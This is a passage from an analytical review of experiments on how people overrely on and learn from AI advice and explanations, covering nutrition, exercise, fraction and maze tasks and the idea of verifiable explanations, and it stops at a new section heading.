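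Clinicians may also change the order of their work to save time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a study of screening in Germany, found that the AI's "normal" tag was visible in the list of scans waiting for review. Some radiologists read all the scans with that tag in one quick batch, then switched to software without the AI for the rest. They therefore knew whether the AI had tagged a scan normal before they opened it. To make radiologists judge each scan before seeing the AI's result, a hospital would have to hide the tag, and they could no longer read the tagged scans in a quick batch.

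## Better decisions with and without learning: nutrition and exercise tasks

Most of the experiments so far scored only the decisions people made while the AI was available. But people who will sometimes have to work without an AI, or judge whether its advice is good, also need to know the subject. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested three designs that all helped people make better decisions about nutrition. People measurably learned from only one of them, the explanation-only design, in which the AI shows relevant information but no recommended answer. But in later experiments on choosing exercises, that design led people into more mistakes when the AI was wrong and did not reliably teach them more.

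### Three questions about each fact

Participants compared pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions about each of eight facts, in this order: a pre-test, a question with the help being evaluated, and a post-test without help. Questions about different facts were mixed at random, so several others could come between two about avocados.

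The help came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant. Participants read that it was usually right, but in fact it never made a mistake.

Each experiment compared one AI design with two baselines, and every participant used all three. With minimal feedback, people answered alone and then found out only whether they were right. With explanation feedback, they also saw a one-sentence explanation after answering. The Meal Assistant gave the same one-sentence explanations, but people did not find out whether their answers were right.

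Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement with a formula from education research, normalised change. A person's score is the share of questions they got right, from 0 to 1. If the score rises after the pre-test,

change = (later score − pre-test score) ÷ (1 − pre-test score),

and if it falls,

change = (later score − pre-test score) ÷ pre-test score.

An unchanged score counts as 0. For example, someone who got one of three pre-test questions right and two of three post-test questions right has a change of (2/3 − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement. The researchers called the result "immediate benefit" when the later score came from the questions with help, and "learning" when it came from the post-test.

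When people start with high scores, a lucky gain raises the learning score more than an unlucky loss lowers it. Going from two right answers to three gives a change of 1, while going from three to two gives only −1/3. Someone who learns nothing and has a 70% chance of getting each question right would average about 0.12 over three questions. A positive learning score therefore shows that people learned only if it is higher than the score for minimal feedback, which was between 0.14 and 0.19.

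### Learning from an explanation without an answer

| AI design | Immediate benefit | Learning | Learning with minimal feedback | Learning with explanation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with explanation (251 people) | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Answer first (268 people) | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three designs gave significantly more immediate benefit than either baseline. But people did not learn significantly more from a recommendation with an explanation than from minimal feedback. People could learn from the explanations, since they learned significantly more when they saw the same sentences as feedback.

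The answer-first design, which the paper calls "update", did not teach people either. Gajos and Mamykina had expected it to, because answering first had reduced overreliance in the 2021 meal experiment. People's first answers were no better than those in the baselines, and their final answers improved because they revised them after seeing the recommendation. The lack of learning is puzzling because in both this design and explanation feedback, people committed to an answer and then read the same sentence.

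Gajos and Mamykina offer several possible reasons. People may have paid more attention to an explanation they attributed to human experts than to one from an AI. They may also have read feedback on their answer more carefully than information that seemed optional. Or they may have accepted or rejected the recommended meal without connecting the explanation to what they already knew. If so, answering first might reduce overreliance by making people reflect on their own knowledge and stick to their own judgment, which is roughly what the veterinary radiologists did. Certainty may have mattered too. Explanation feedback left no doubt about who was wrong, whereas people who disagreed with the Meal Assistant could suppose it had made a mistake.

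The idea for the explanation-only design came from research on navigation. In an experiment by Dey and colleagues that the paper describes, people found their way equally well with and without turn arrows, but learned significantly more without them. People using the explanation-only design also had to draw the conclusion themselves. For example, they might read that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates and then have to work out which meal to choose. They learned significantly more than with minimal feedback (*p* = 0.0007) and about as much as with explanation feedback.

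A replication confirmed all the significant differences. The paper gives the replication's sample as 270 in some places and 300 in others, but the gender breakdown adds up to 300, so 300 is probably correct. Most participants in the original explanation-only experiment were paid workers from Mechanical Turk, whereas most in the other two experiments were unpaid volunteers from LabintheWild, a website where people take tests to see how they compare with others. The replication used only volunteers, so the learning was not limited to paid workers. However, no experiment directly compared the explanation-only design with another AI design.

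The screen layout also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation in the explanation-only design and to the recommended answer in the others. Gajos and Mamykina think this mattered little, because people learned from explanation feedback without any arrows.

A bigger limitation is that the Meal Assistant was always right, so the experiments could not measure overreliance. The post-test also came in the same session, with a median time of six minutes for the whole study, and participants may have forgotten what they had learned by the next day.

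With the explanation-only design, people with high Need for Cognition scores learned significantly more than those with low scores (0.388 versus 0.255, *p* = 0.02). There was no such difference with either kind of feedback. Removing the recommendation may therefore be most helpful to people who already enjoy thinking.

### Choosing the kind of help for each question

If different people benefit from different designs, a system could in principle choose a design for each person. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a task about exercise. Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises for that person. One was Daniel, a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible. An expert in kinesiology, the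 study of human movement, decided which set was better.

There were four kinds of help: none, a recommendation with explanation, an explanation only, and a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation on request. The researchers first collected data from 142 people, who each answered 24 questions with varying kinds of help and nine test questions without any. They then used reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding which actions lead to the best results, in the following steps:

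1. They sorted the questions into 64 possible situations. A situation combined the person's Need for Cognition (high or low), their initial knowledge, their success so far on similar questions, the topic that decided the answer (such as safety or the person's goal), and whether the AI was right.
2. They gave each decision a reward. To optimise accuracy, they rewarded a correct answer to the current question. To optimise learning, they rewarded a correct answer to a later test question on the same topic, without the AI.
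3. An algorithm called Q-learning used the data to estimate how much reward each kind of help would bring in each situation. For learning, the estimate also took account of rewards from subsequent questions.
4. For each situation, they chose the kind of help with the highest estimate. The resulting list of choices is called a policy.

The reward can be written as

reward = (1 − λ) × (correct now) + λ × (correct later without the AI),

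where λ is 0 for the accuracy policy and 1 for the learning policy. Setting it to 0.5 gives a combined policy. The data for these estimates were thin. With 64 situations and four kinds of help there are 256 combinations, and 142 people answering 24 questions each provide an average of only about 13 decisions per combination.

The accuracy policy mostly showed a recommendation with an explanation when the AI was right and withheld help when the AI was wrong. For people with low Need for Cognition scores, it sometimes offered the button instead of withholding help. This had much the same effect as giving no help, because low scorers pressed the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for high scorers. These figures support the suspicion that on-request designs reduce overreliance partly because people never see the advice.

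No real system could follow this accuracy policy, because it depends on knowing when the AI is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A developer could use the AI's confidence instead, but people would still see its confident mistakes.

The learning policy mainly gave low scorers explanations without recommendations. For high scorers, recommendations with explanations were often the better choice, perhaps because these people read explanations anyway.

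### Accuracy was easier to improve than learning

The first test of the policies had 316 participants. They answered six questions alone, then 21 with the AI available, then six more alone. The AI was right on 15 of the 21 (71.4%). Some participants got the accuracy policy, some got the learning policy, and the rest got a recommendation with an explanation every time.

Both high and low scorers made significantly more accurate decisions with the accuracy policy than with the standard design. High scorers averaged 75% with the policy, achieving complementary performance by beating both their own unaided accuracy (59%) and the AI's (71.4%). This is less impressive than it would be with an ordinary AI, because the system usually withheld help when the AI was wrong. If high scorers matched their unaided 59% on the questions where the AI was wrong, they needed only about 81% on the rest to average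 75%.

Low scorers learned significantly more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy (*p* = 0.02), which often gave people no information to learn from. High scorers learned about the same amount with either. Neither group learned significantly more with the learning policy than with the standard design, and low scorers learned almost the same amount with both (*p* = 0.80).

The second test had 964 participants and six policies, including the combined policy, one that gave only explanations on every question, and one that chose the type of help at random. The AI was right on 11 of 15 questions, or 73.3%. The accuracy policy again led to significantly better decisions than the learning policy, and to better decisions than the three approaches that did not adapt to the situation. This time low scorers achieved complementary performance, with 77% accuracy.

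Learning did not differ significantly among the six policies for either group. The researchers think people had too little chance to learn, because lengthening the pre-test and post-test to measure learning better left only five questions with help per topic instead of seven. The explanations may also have left out what people most needed. They gave facts about exercises but did not show how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences.

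People judged their own learning poorly. In the second test, high scorers believed they had learned significantly more with the accuracy and combined policies than with the learning policy or the standard design, but their test results did not differ significantly.

### Learning from a misleading explanation

After the first test, the researchers compared the kinds of help individually and found a paradox. Explanation-only help led to significantly more overreliance than the other kinds, including recommendations with explanations. Yet it was also the main kind of help in the policy from which low scorers had learned more. (There was no recommended answer to accept in this case, so overreliance here means choosing the wrong set of exercises after an explanation that favoured it.)

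The way the researchers constructed the AI's mistakes helps explain this. Even when the AI was wrong, its explanation was a true statement about exercise. For a person who wanted to become more flexible, the AI might point out that running would make full use of the intensity they could manage. A participant could learn this fact about running and still choose the wrong exercises.

Buçinca and colleagues checked the paradox in the second test. Low scorers who saw only explanations overrelied significantly more than those who got the standard design (*p* = 0.04), and the paper reports that they also learned significantly more (*p* = 0.04). High scorers showed neither effect clearly. The learning result is uncertain because the reported test statistic gives *p* = 0.04 only if the test compared three groups. For two groups, it gives about 0.075, so either the paper misreports the statistic or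 the difference was not quite significant.

The researchers also checked whether the people who overrelied most in the first test learned least. If shallow thinking caused both problems, overreliance and learning should have been negatively correlated. They found practically no correlation (*r* = 0.008, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.12). They concluded that people sometimes overrely because they have thought about a misleading explanation and found it plausible.

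This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because unreliable measures hide real relationships. As a rule,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other),

where reliability is how consistently a measure ranks the same people, from 0 to 1. Each person's overreliance depended on at most six questions, and their learning on a six-question post-test. If both measures had a reliability of 0.3, a true correlation of −0.35 would show up as about −0.1, which is within the confidence interval. The data rule out a strong link between the scores, but not a moderate link between the underlying tendencies.

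The comparison between designs is more persuasive. Explanation-only help increased overreliance without any sign of reducing learning. Answering first reduced overreliance in the 2021 meal experiment but produced no detectable learning in the nutrition experiment. The tasks were different, but both results are hard to explain if overreliance and learning simply reflect how deeply people think.

People may take in information without questioning it. Someone who gets only an explanation has to read it to benefit from the AI, but has no particular reason to doubt it. They may find the conclusion more convincing because they reached it themselves, much as the people in Koehler's review became more confident in claims they had explained. A reader who is attentive but trusting would learn a lot while still overrelying heavily on the AI.

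The two papers also report different but compatible findings about who benefits from explanations without recommendations. In the nutrition experiments, high scorers learned more than low scorers who used the same design. In the exercise experiments, comparing designs within each group suggested that this one helped only low scorers. Perhaps high scorers learn more in general but depend less on a design that makes them read.

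### Explaining why a likely answer is wrong

People can also learn from an explanation when the AI still gives a recommendation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) kept the recommendation and changed the explanation. They argue that most explanations are one-sided because they justify the AI's answer without addressing the answer the person had in mind. A contrastive explanation compares the two answers.

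In another exercise task, participants chose from seven exercises for Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended pilates, and a one-sided explanation listed everything in its favour, including its moderate intensity and suitability for groups. In the contrastive version, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

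To predict the likely wrong answer, the researchers scored exercises on how well they fitted a person's fitness, goals and preferences. They fitted one set of weights to an expert's choices and another to the choices of untrained people. The exercise that untrained people would be most likely to choose, other than the AI's recommendation, became the alternative. The researchers then used the expert's weights to find the factors on which the two exercises differed:

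difference on a factor = expert's weight × (fit of recommended exercise − fit of alternative).

A language model, GPT-4, turned these differences into a short explanation.

The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. They answered five questions alone, then 14 with any help their group received, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. The table leaves out one group, which saw contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise.

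| | Correct on the post-test | Correct on the 14 main questions | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | 31% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely answer | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Answer first, then contrast with own answer | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People who saw contrasts with a likely answer learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations (*p* = 0.02), and their decisions were about as accurate. They scored eight percentage points higher on the learning test, or 0.4 of a question out of five. People who saw contrasts with a random exercise scored 41%, which was lower than with a likely answer, but not significantly so (*p* = 0.09), so it is unclear how much of the learning benefit depends on predicting people's mistakes.

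The comparison with no AI is less trustworthy because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% from the AI groups but not from the no-AI group. Careless or confused people could therefore remain in the no-AI group and lower its average. This does not affect the comparison between the two kinds of explanation.

Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people with AI help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. In these cases, the AI recommended the most likely human mistake and compared it with the next most likely one, so both exercises on the screen were wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that participants picked the better of two bad options. The result might differ if the alternative were sometimes correct.

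Answering first did not reduce overreliance either, unlike in the 2021 experiment. The researchers suspect that people found it persuasive to read why their own answer was worse than the AI's. People also liked this design less. They felt less competent and less connected to the AI than people in the other AI groups, and less free to choose than people who saw a contrast before answering. These differences were significant, so they are better evidence of a trade-off than the 2021 ratings. But people may have been reacting to the AI's criticism of their answers rather than to having to answer first.

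The learning benefit also varied between people. Among those shown contrasts to a likely answer, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% on the post-test, compared with 42% for those who scored low (*p* = 0.01). Need for Cognition made no significant difference.

### When the AI disappears

The nutrition and exercise experiments tested whether people learn from an AI. People who let an AI do the work may also miss out on practice. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test. Some could use GPT-5 in a sidebar. On the fraction problems, the researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem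 and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing a single word. After a practice session, the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone.

| | Solved with AI earlier | Solved with no AI earlier | Skipped with AI earlier | Skipped with no AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
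| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the AI solved significantly fewer of the final questions in all three experiments. They also skipped more questions, though the difference was not significant in the second experiment (*p* = 0.24). Because there was no penalty for a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence.

The first experiment overstates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with an AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The researchers therefore kept 185 of the 191 people with an AI but only 120 of the 163 without one. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a pre-test that everyone took alone, and excluded similar shares of both groups. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to six points, which is about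 a fifth of a question per person.

In the second experiment, 61% of people with the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for those who said they had not used it. People chose how to use the AI, so this does not prove that asking for answers lowered their scores. Those who said they had not used it also did better than the group that never had it (77%). They could hardly have learned from an AI they did not use, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The groups had similar pre-test scores, but the pre-test had only three easy problems and was a crude measure of ability.

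The main result can also be interpreted in more than one way. People without the AI had practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Much of their advantage could come from this practice rather than from the AI weakening anyone's existing skills. The skipping may partly reflect annoyance at suddenly losing a convenient tool, especially as pay did not depend on the answers. The sessions lasted only about 13 to 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts or builds up with regular use.

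Other studies had similar findings. The Decoder's *Just ten minutes of using AI as an answer machine* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 52 mostly junior programmers worked with an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a later knowledge test. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later had to work alone. A version that guided students more like a tutor, instead of just answering, prevented part of the harm.

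## Tasks where explanations did reduce overreliance

In five maze experiments published in 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the AI's mistakes were easy to see. In most earlier experiments, explanations had done little to stop people accepting wrong advice, and forcing them to think first had looked more promising. The researchers suspected that this was partly due to the choice of tasks. Checking the highlighted words in a short review takes about as long as judging the review, and checking an argument about an LSAT question takes about as much work as answering the question. It is unclear how many important decisions resemble the maze task.

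### When checking is worth the effort

Behavioural economists have proposed that people weigh the effort of thinking against its expected benefit, mostly unconsciously. Vasconcelos and colleagues applied this idea to AI advice. A person can solve the task alone, check the AI's answer, or save effort by accepting the advice. An explanation should then reduce overreliance only if it makes checking the answer take much less effort than doing the task.

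The researchers put this in words, but a simple version in symbols makes its implications clearer. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *B* the value of a right answer to the person, *s* the effort of solving the problem and *v* the effort of checking the explanation, all in the same units. Assume that people who solve or check never make mistakes. Compared with accepting everything, engaging then gains them (1 − *p*) × *B* on average. Without an explanation, it costs them *s*. With one, they can check first and solve the problem only when the AI turns out to be wrong, which costs *v* + (1 − *p*) × *s*. The explanation therefore stops them from accepting advice blindly only if

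*v* + (1 − *p*) × *s* < (1 − *p*) × *B* < *s*.

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer is worth 50 units, so engaging with the task instead of just accepting the AI's advice gains 10 units on average. If solving the task takes 5 units of effort, people will engage anyway, and there is no overreliance for an explanation to reduce. If solving takes 20, they will accept the advice unless it is easy to check. With an explanation that takes 2 units to check, the average total effort is 6, because people only need to solve the task themselves in the 20% of cases where the AI is wrong. Checking is then worthwhile. With an explanation that takes 15 units to check, the total is 19, and people will still accept the advice.

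### The maze experiments

Participants had to work out which of a maze's four possible exits connected to the start, and a simulated AI recommended one. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares, which the researchers called easy, medium and hard. They tested candidate mazes on six people without an AI. They kept an easy maze only if all six solved it, and a medium or hard maze only if at least one person failed.

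In pilot studies, people got 83.5% of answers right without help, so the researchers set the AI's accuracy at 80%. Participants first did practice tasks with feedback on whether their answers were correct. They got no feedback in the main part, where it might have changed their opinion of the AI.

The researchers used four kinds of explanation:

- The drawn route showed the AI's path on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.
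- The written directions gave the same path in words such as "left, up, right", with one word for each step.
- The interrupted route stopped at the wall that the AI had crossed.
- The two-colour route turned blue after that wall.

The first study had 340 participants, half with no explanation and half with the drawn route. In each half, 85 people did 30 easy and medium mazes, with wrong advice on six, and the other 85 did 15 hard mazes. The second study added 170 people who got written directions, and the third added 31 who saw the interrupted or two-colour route. Another 114 people took part in a study of payment, and 76 in a study of how much participants valued the explanations.

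The paper plots the overreliance rates and gives the differences between conditions as estimates from a statistical model. These appear to be differences in log-odds; they cannot be percentage points, because one of the intervals runs to 154. On the log-odds scale, a difference of 1.74 means the odds of following wrong advice are about 5.7 times as high in one condition as in the other. The last column of this table converts each estimate for a person who would follow wrong advice half the time in the first condition named.

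| Comparison | Fall in log-odds (95% interval) | A 50% rate would become |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation: medium mazes, then easy | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 2% |
| Easy mazes: no explanation, then drawn route | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 46% |
| Medium mazes: no explanation, then drawn route | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 29% |
| Hard mazes: no explanation, then drawn route | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15% |
| Medium mazes: written directions, then drawn route | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 16% |
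| Hard mazes: written directions, then drawn route | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 16% |
| Hard mazes: 1-cent bonus, then 50-cent bonus | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 28% |
| Hard mazes with bonuses: no explanation, then drawn route | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 8% |

Nine of the researchers' eleven hypotheses held, including the two about how much people valued explanations. People followed more wrong advice when the mazes were harder, and the drawn route clearly reduced this in the hard mazes. In an unplanned analysis, it also raised overall accuracy in those mazes. This result was better than those from the beer reviews and the 2021 meal experiment, where people who did better on one kind of advice, right or wrong, did worse on the other.

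The results did not support the hypothesis that the drawn route would also reduce overreliance in medium mazes. The estimate was in the predicted direction, but its interval included zero. A figure caption in *When Do XAI Methods Work?* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper on the first study, reports a reduction in medium mazes, but the paper's text and statistics contradict it.

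The evidence that explanations help more on harder tasks is weaker than the summary suggests. The interval for easy mazes reaches 2.17, so those data are compatible with an effect larger than the estimate of 1.74 for hard mazes. People rarely followed wrong advice on easy mazes, which left little for an explanation to improve. The researchers tested for an effect at each difficulty level but did not report a test of whether the effects differed.

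### Making the mistake obvious

Written directions neither reduced nor increased overreliance compared with no explanation, at any level of difficulty. The lack of an increase counts against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation makes people trust the AI. The researchers recruited the people with written directions separately, after the first study, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, written and drawn routes contain the same information, so the large gap between their results is what one would expect if the effort of checking matters.

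Nobody who saw the two-colour route followed wrong advice. However, only 15 people saw it, and each received wrong advice about three times, which gives about 45 decisions in total, so the true rate of following wrong advice could easily be a few percent. The interrupted route also did much better than no explanation, but with 16 people it was not clearly better than the ordinary drawn route.

No ordinary AI could provide the two-colour route, because a system that could detect where its route crossed a wall could also detect that its answer was wrong and withhold it. The accuracy policy in the exercise experiments required the same information about errors, which an ordinary AI would not have. A separate program that checks an AI's work could highlight mistakes this way, but only for tasks with rules that a program can check.

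### Paying people to be right

In the first three studies, participants earned $4 for about 20 minutes, however many mazes they got right, so they had no direct financial reason to check the AI's answers. In the fourth, all the mazes were hard, and each participant earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. If the AI is wrong on a fifth of the mazes, someone who corrects every mistake gains an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower. Overreliance was lower at the higher rate, though each person saw only about two wrong recommendations at each rate.

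The effect of the bonus is probably the best evidence that people can choose to be more careful. The bonus changed neither the maze nor the AI's advice, so people must have been capable of catching mistakes they accepted when paid a cent. This also suggests that experiments with poorly paid volunteers may overstate how often people accept bad advice when they have something to lose. Busy professionals have more to lose, but they also have less time. The researchers cite a study in which clinicians had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that someone had validated the tool.

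### What people would give up for an explanation

The fifth study measured how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's answer and earning a smaller sum, starting at 50, for doing it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller sum after each of five choices. They used the difference between 100 and the final sum to measure how much the explanation was worth to that person.

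People paid about 17 more credits for a drawn route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions, though the second difference is worth less than two cents per maze. Still, they paid more for the explanations that helped them more. In the food experiment, most people making decisions preferred the style that left them worse at catching mistakes. The results may differ because people can clearly tell how much work an explanation saves them in a maze, whereas a list of ingredients can seem helpful when it isn't.

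Under the printed rule for adjusting the sums, someone who kept choosing the explanation would get offers of 50, then 25, then 37.5, although the offers should keep falling. If the researchers used this rule, a person who would have given up nearly everything for an explanation would seem to value it at about 67 credits. This may only be a misprint, and it would affect both sides of each comparison, so the direction of the results is probably right.

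### Effort or bias?

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is at least partly a strategic choice, rather than an unavoidable result of how people think. The maze results fit this view, but they also fit dual-process theory fairly well, because money can prompt slow, deliberate thinking and an obvious mistake can interrupt fast thinking. Since the researchers say that people weigh effort against benefits subconsciously, the two accounts often predict the same behaviour.

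A bigger problem is that the cost-benefit account can be fitted to almost any result after the fact. The researchers suggest that explanations failed on the reviews because the task was too easy, and on the LSAT questions because the explanations were too complicated. Both are plausible, but neither is based on a measurement of effort. They give two explanations for the forcing designs. One is that forcing makes relying on the AI take more effort, which makes sense. The other is that forcing makes the task harder, but their own maze results imply that this should have increased overreliance.

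Before the mazes, the researchers ran two studies in which participants answered questions about Wikipedia articles and the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. They had preregistered similar hypotheses, but saw no sign of a large effect and stopped early. They now think the harder version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was still easy because people could skim for key words. At least 17 of 57 participants in one group of the second study described doing this. That may well be right, but the researchers tested their account on mazes after finding little support for it on a more realistic task. In pilots, they also found that small changes to the screen, such as a progress bar or a name for the AI, affected the results.

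The results for Need for Cognition were unclear. The second hypothesis that failed was that Need for Cognition would change the effect of explanations in hard mazes. In an unplanned analysis of medium mazes, explanations made more difference for people with low scores. If that result holds up, verifiable explanations would favour low scorers, unlike the forcing designs of Buçinca and colleagues, which seemed to favour high scorers.

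### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalizes the same idea, arguing that an explanation leads to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. How faithfully the explanation describes the AI's reasoning matters much less for a single decision. This goes against much of the research on explainable AI, which aims to show how a model reached its answer.

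A drawn route through a maze passes their test. Finding a route may mean trying many dead ends, but checking one only means following it and looking for walls. Fok and Weld compare this to a well-known class of problems in computer science, the NP-complete problems, whose solutions are easy to check but seem very hard to find. (The comparison is loose, since computers solve mazes quickly, but people do not.)

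Highlighting words in a review doesn't make the AI's answer easier to verify. A review can contain the highlighted praise and still be negative overall, so a person has to read the whole review to check whether the rest outweighs the praise, which is the original task. Highlighting does help with a factual question. If someone asks where Einstein was born and the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm, they can verify the answer by reading that sentence.

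Even in a maze, checking the AI's route can confirm its exit but can't rule it out. If the route goes through a wall, the route is wrong, but the exit may still be right, so the person has to find the right exit or guess. In the maze experiments, people who rejected a wrong exit and guessed another counted as avoiding overreliance, even if their guess was also wrong, so overreliance could fall further than accuracy rose.

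Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 tasks from earlier studies. On the five where they judged that explanations allowed verification, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24 tasks, including the reviews and the LSAT questions, and on those three people with AI help did just as well without the explanations.

The match between verifiability and success is striking but less conclusive than it looks. Fok and Weld themselves classified the explanations after the results were published, and verifiability is a matter of degree. Two of the five successes also used interactive explanations, so the interactivity may have helped. The table lists the mazes as a success, but Vasconcelos and colleagues compared accuracy only with and without explanations. They did not report a test against people alone or the AI alone.

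### Which important decisions can people verify?

For many of the decisions that motivated this research, no explanation can let people verify the AI's prediction. Whether a defendant will return to court or a borrower will repay a loan can't be checked when the decision is made, because the outcome lies in the future and depends partly on chance. An explanation can at most show that the AI used bad information, for instance by mistaking one applicant for another.

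Medical diagnosis is a mixed case. If an AI marks a fracture on an X-ray, a radiologist may be able to confirm it at once by looking at the spot. If it predicts heart failure from a combination of small signs, there may be no single spot to check. A mark in the wrong place can expose a flaw, as when an AI bases a lung cancer diagnosis on something outside the lung. However, Fok and Weld point out that the AI may still be right for the wrong reason, and then a person who rejects its answer makes a mistake. A person who doesn't reject the answer outright has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

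People also need enough knowledge to recognise a mistake. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, but the heatmaps shown to hospital clinicians in the survey did little to help them notice that the AI was biased. Checking a heatmap should have been much quicker than making a diagnosis, so making the explanation easy to check was evidently not enough to prevent overreliance.

The alien task raises a similar doubt. Participants could check its explanations against written rules, but they often followed bad advice even without timers. The task had no group without explanations, so participants might have made even more mistakes without them. Timers, which give participants more reason not to spend time checking, increased overreliance on immediate advice, as the cost-benefit account would predict.

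Verification looks most realistic for narrower questions inside a larger decision. A doctor can check a quotation from a patient's record, and an accountant can check a sum, even if neither can verify the final judgment. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos said that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to check than the task takes to do, and that "maybe we need to build some."

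### Showing only part of the explanation

De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations as a form of cognitive forcing. A partial explanation leaves something out so that people have to work out the rest, which might help if they ignore explanations that are too easy to accept. The researchers asked 264 people to find shortest paths in graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines, and 210 people to correct text. Participants saw no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

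De Jong and colleagues found that partial explanations worked better than none but worse than complete ones. This reverses the usual pattern, in which ordinary explanations fail and forcing helps. A plausible reason is verifiability. On these tasks, an explanation can contain evidence that people can use to check the answer, so hiding part of it also hides some of that evidence. Fok and Weld had suggested that a maze explanation showing 90% of the route might still save people enough work to be useful. By the same logic, a partial explanation should be more useful than none and less useful than a complete one. If the main problem were that people do not think hard enough, one would expect partial explanations to work best.

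Shortest-path tasks do not fit the theory neatly, though. Fok and Weld predicted that drawing a single route would not produce complementary performance when people have to find the nearest of several exits, because a person can measure the drawn route but cannot tell from it whether a shorter one exists. They thought the AI would need to draw the shortest route to every exit. Overreliance could fall with less information than that, because a person who knows the length of the AI's route can reject the advice after finding one shorter route. The prediction also concerns complementary performance, while the result concerns overreliance, so they do not directly conflict.

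Explanations have a similar limitation when an AI corrects text. A reader who knows the language can often check a suggested correction quickly, especially if the AI gives a reason for it. But these explanations don't help with errors the AI missed, and the reader has to reread the whole text to find them.

The result is not evidence against cognitive forcing in general. The answer-first design only makes people wait for the full explanation. Partial explanations force people to think by withholding information, which isn't worth it when that information would have exposed the mistake. Combining an answer-first design with a full, verifiable explanation might work better than either alone, but this would need to be tested.

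### People who do not look

More recent work gives mixed support to the idea that effort drives overreliance. In the 2026 experiment, step-by-step arguments for a diagnosis did not make radiologists less likely to accept wrong advice. This result fits the verifiability argument, because people can read a plausible argument without being able to confirm its conclusion.

Other researchers doubt that people do much weighing at all. Riva, a psychologist quoted by Communications of the ACM, said that AI explanations often create "an illusion of understanding" and that people tend to process them with System 1. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Wharton School paper whose findings suggest that people tend to adopt an AI's answers without critical thought, which helps them when the AI is right and harms them when it is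 wrong. This uncritical acceptance could be a habit or a reasonable way to save effort with an AI that is usually right, and the behavior would look the same either way.

People also differ in how willing they are to make decisions. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) measured "buckpassing", the tendency to leave decisions to others. People who scored higher were more likely to choose to see ChatGPT's decisions, spent less time looking at its explanations and reported relying on it more. These findings are correlational, and the study did not vary how easy the explanations were to check. If buckpassers find deciding itself burdensome, an explanation that is quick to check may not help them much, because they still have to look at it. A forcing design could work better for them, even on tasks where a full explanation works well for everyone else.

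## Explanations written by language models

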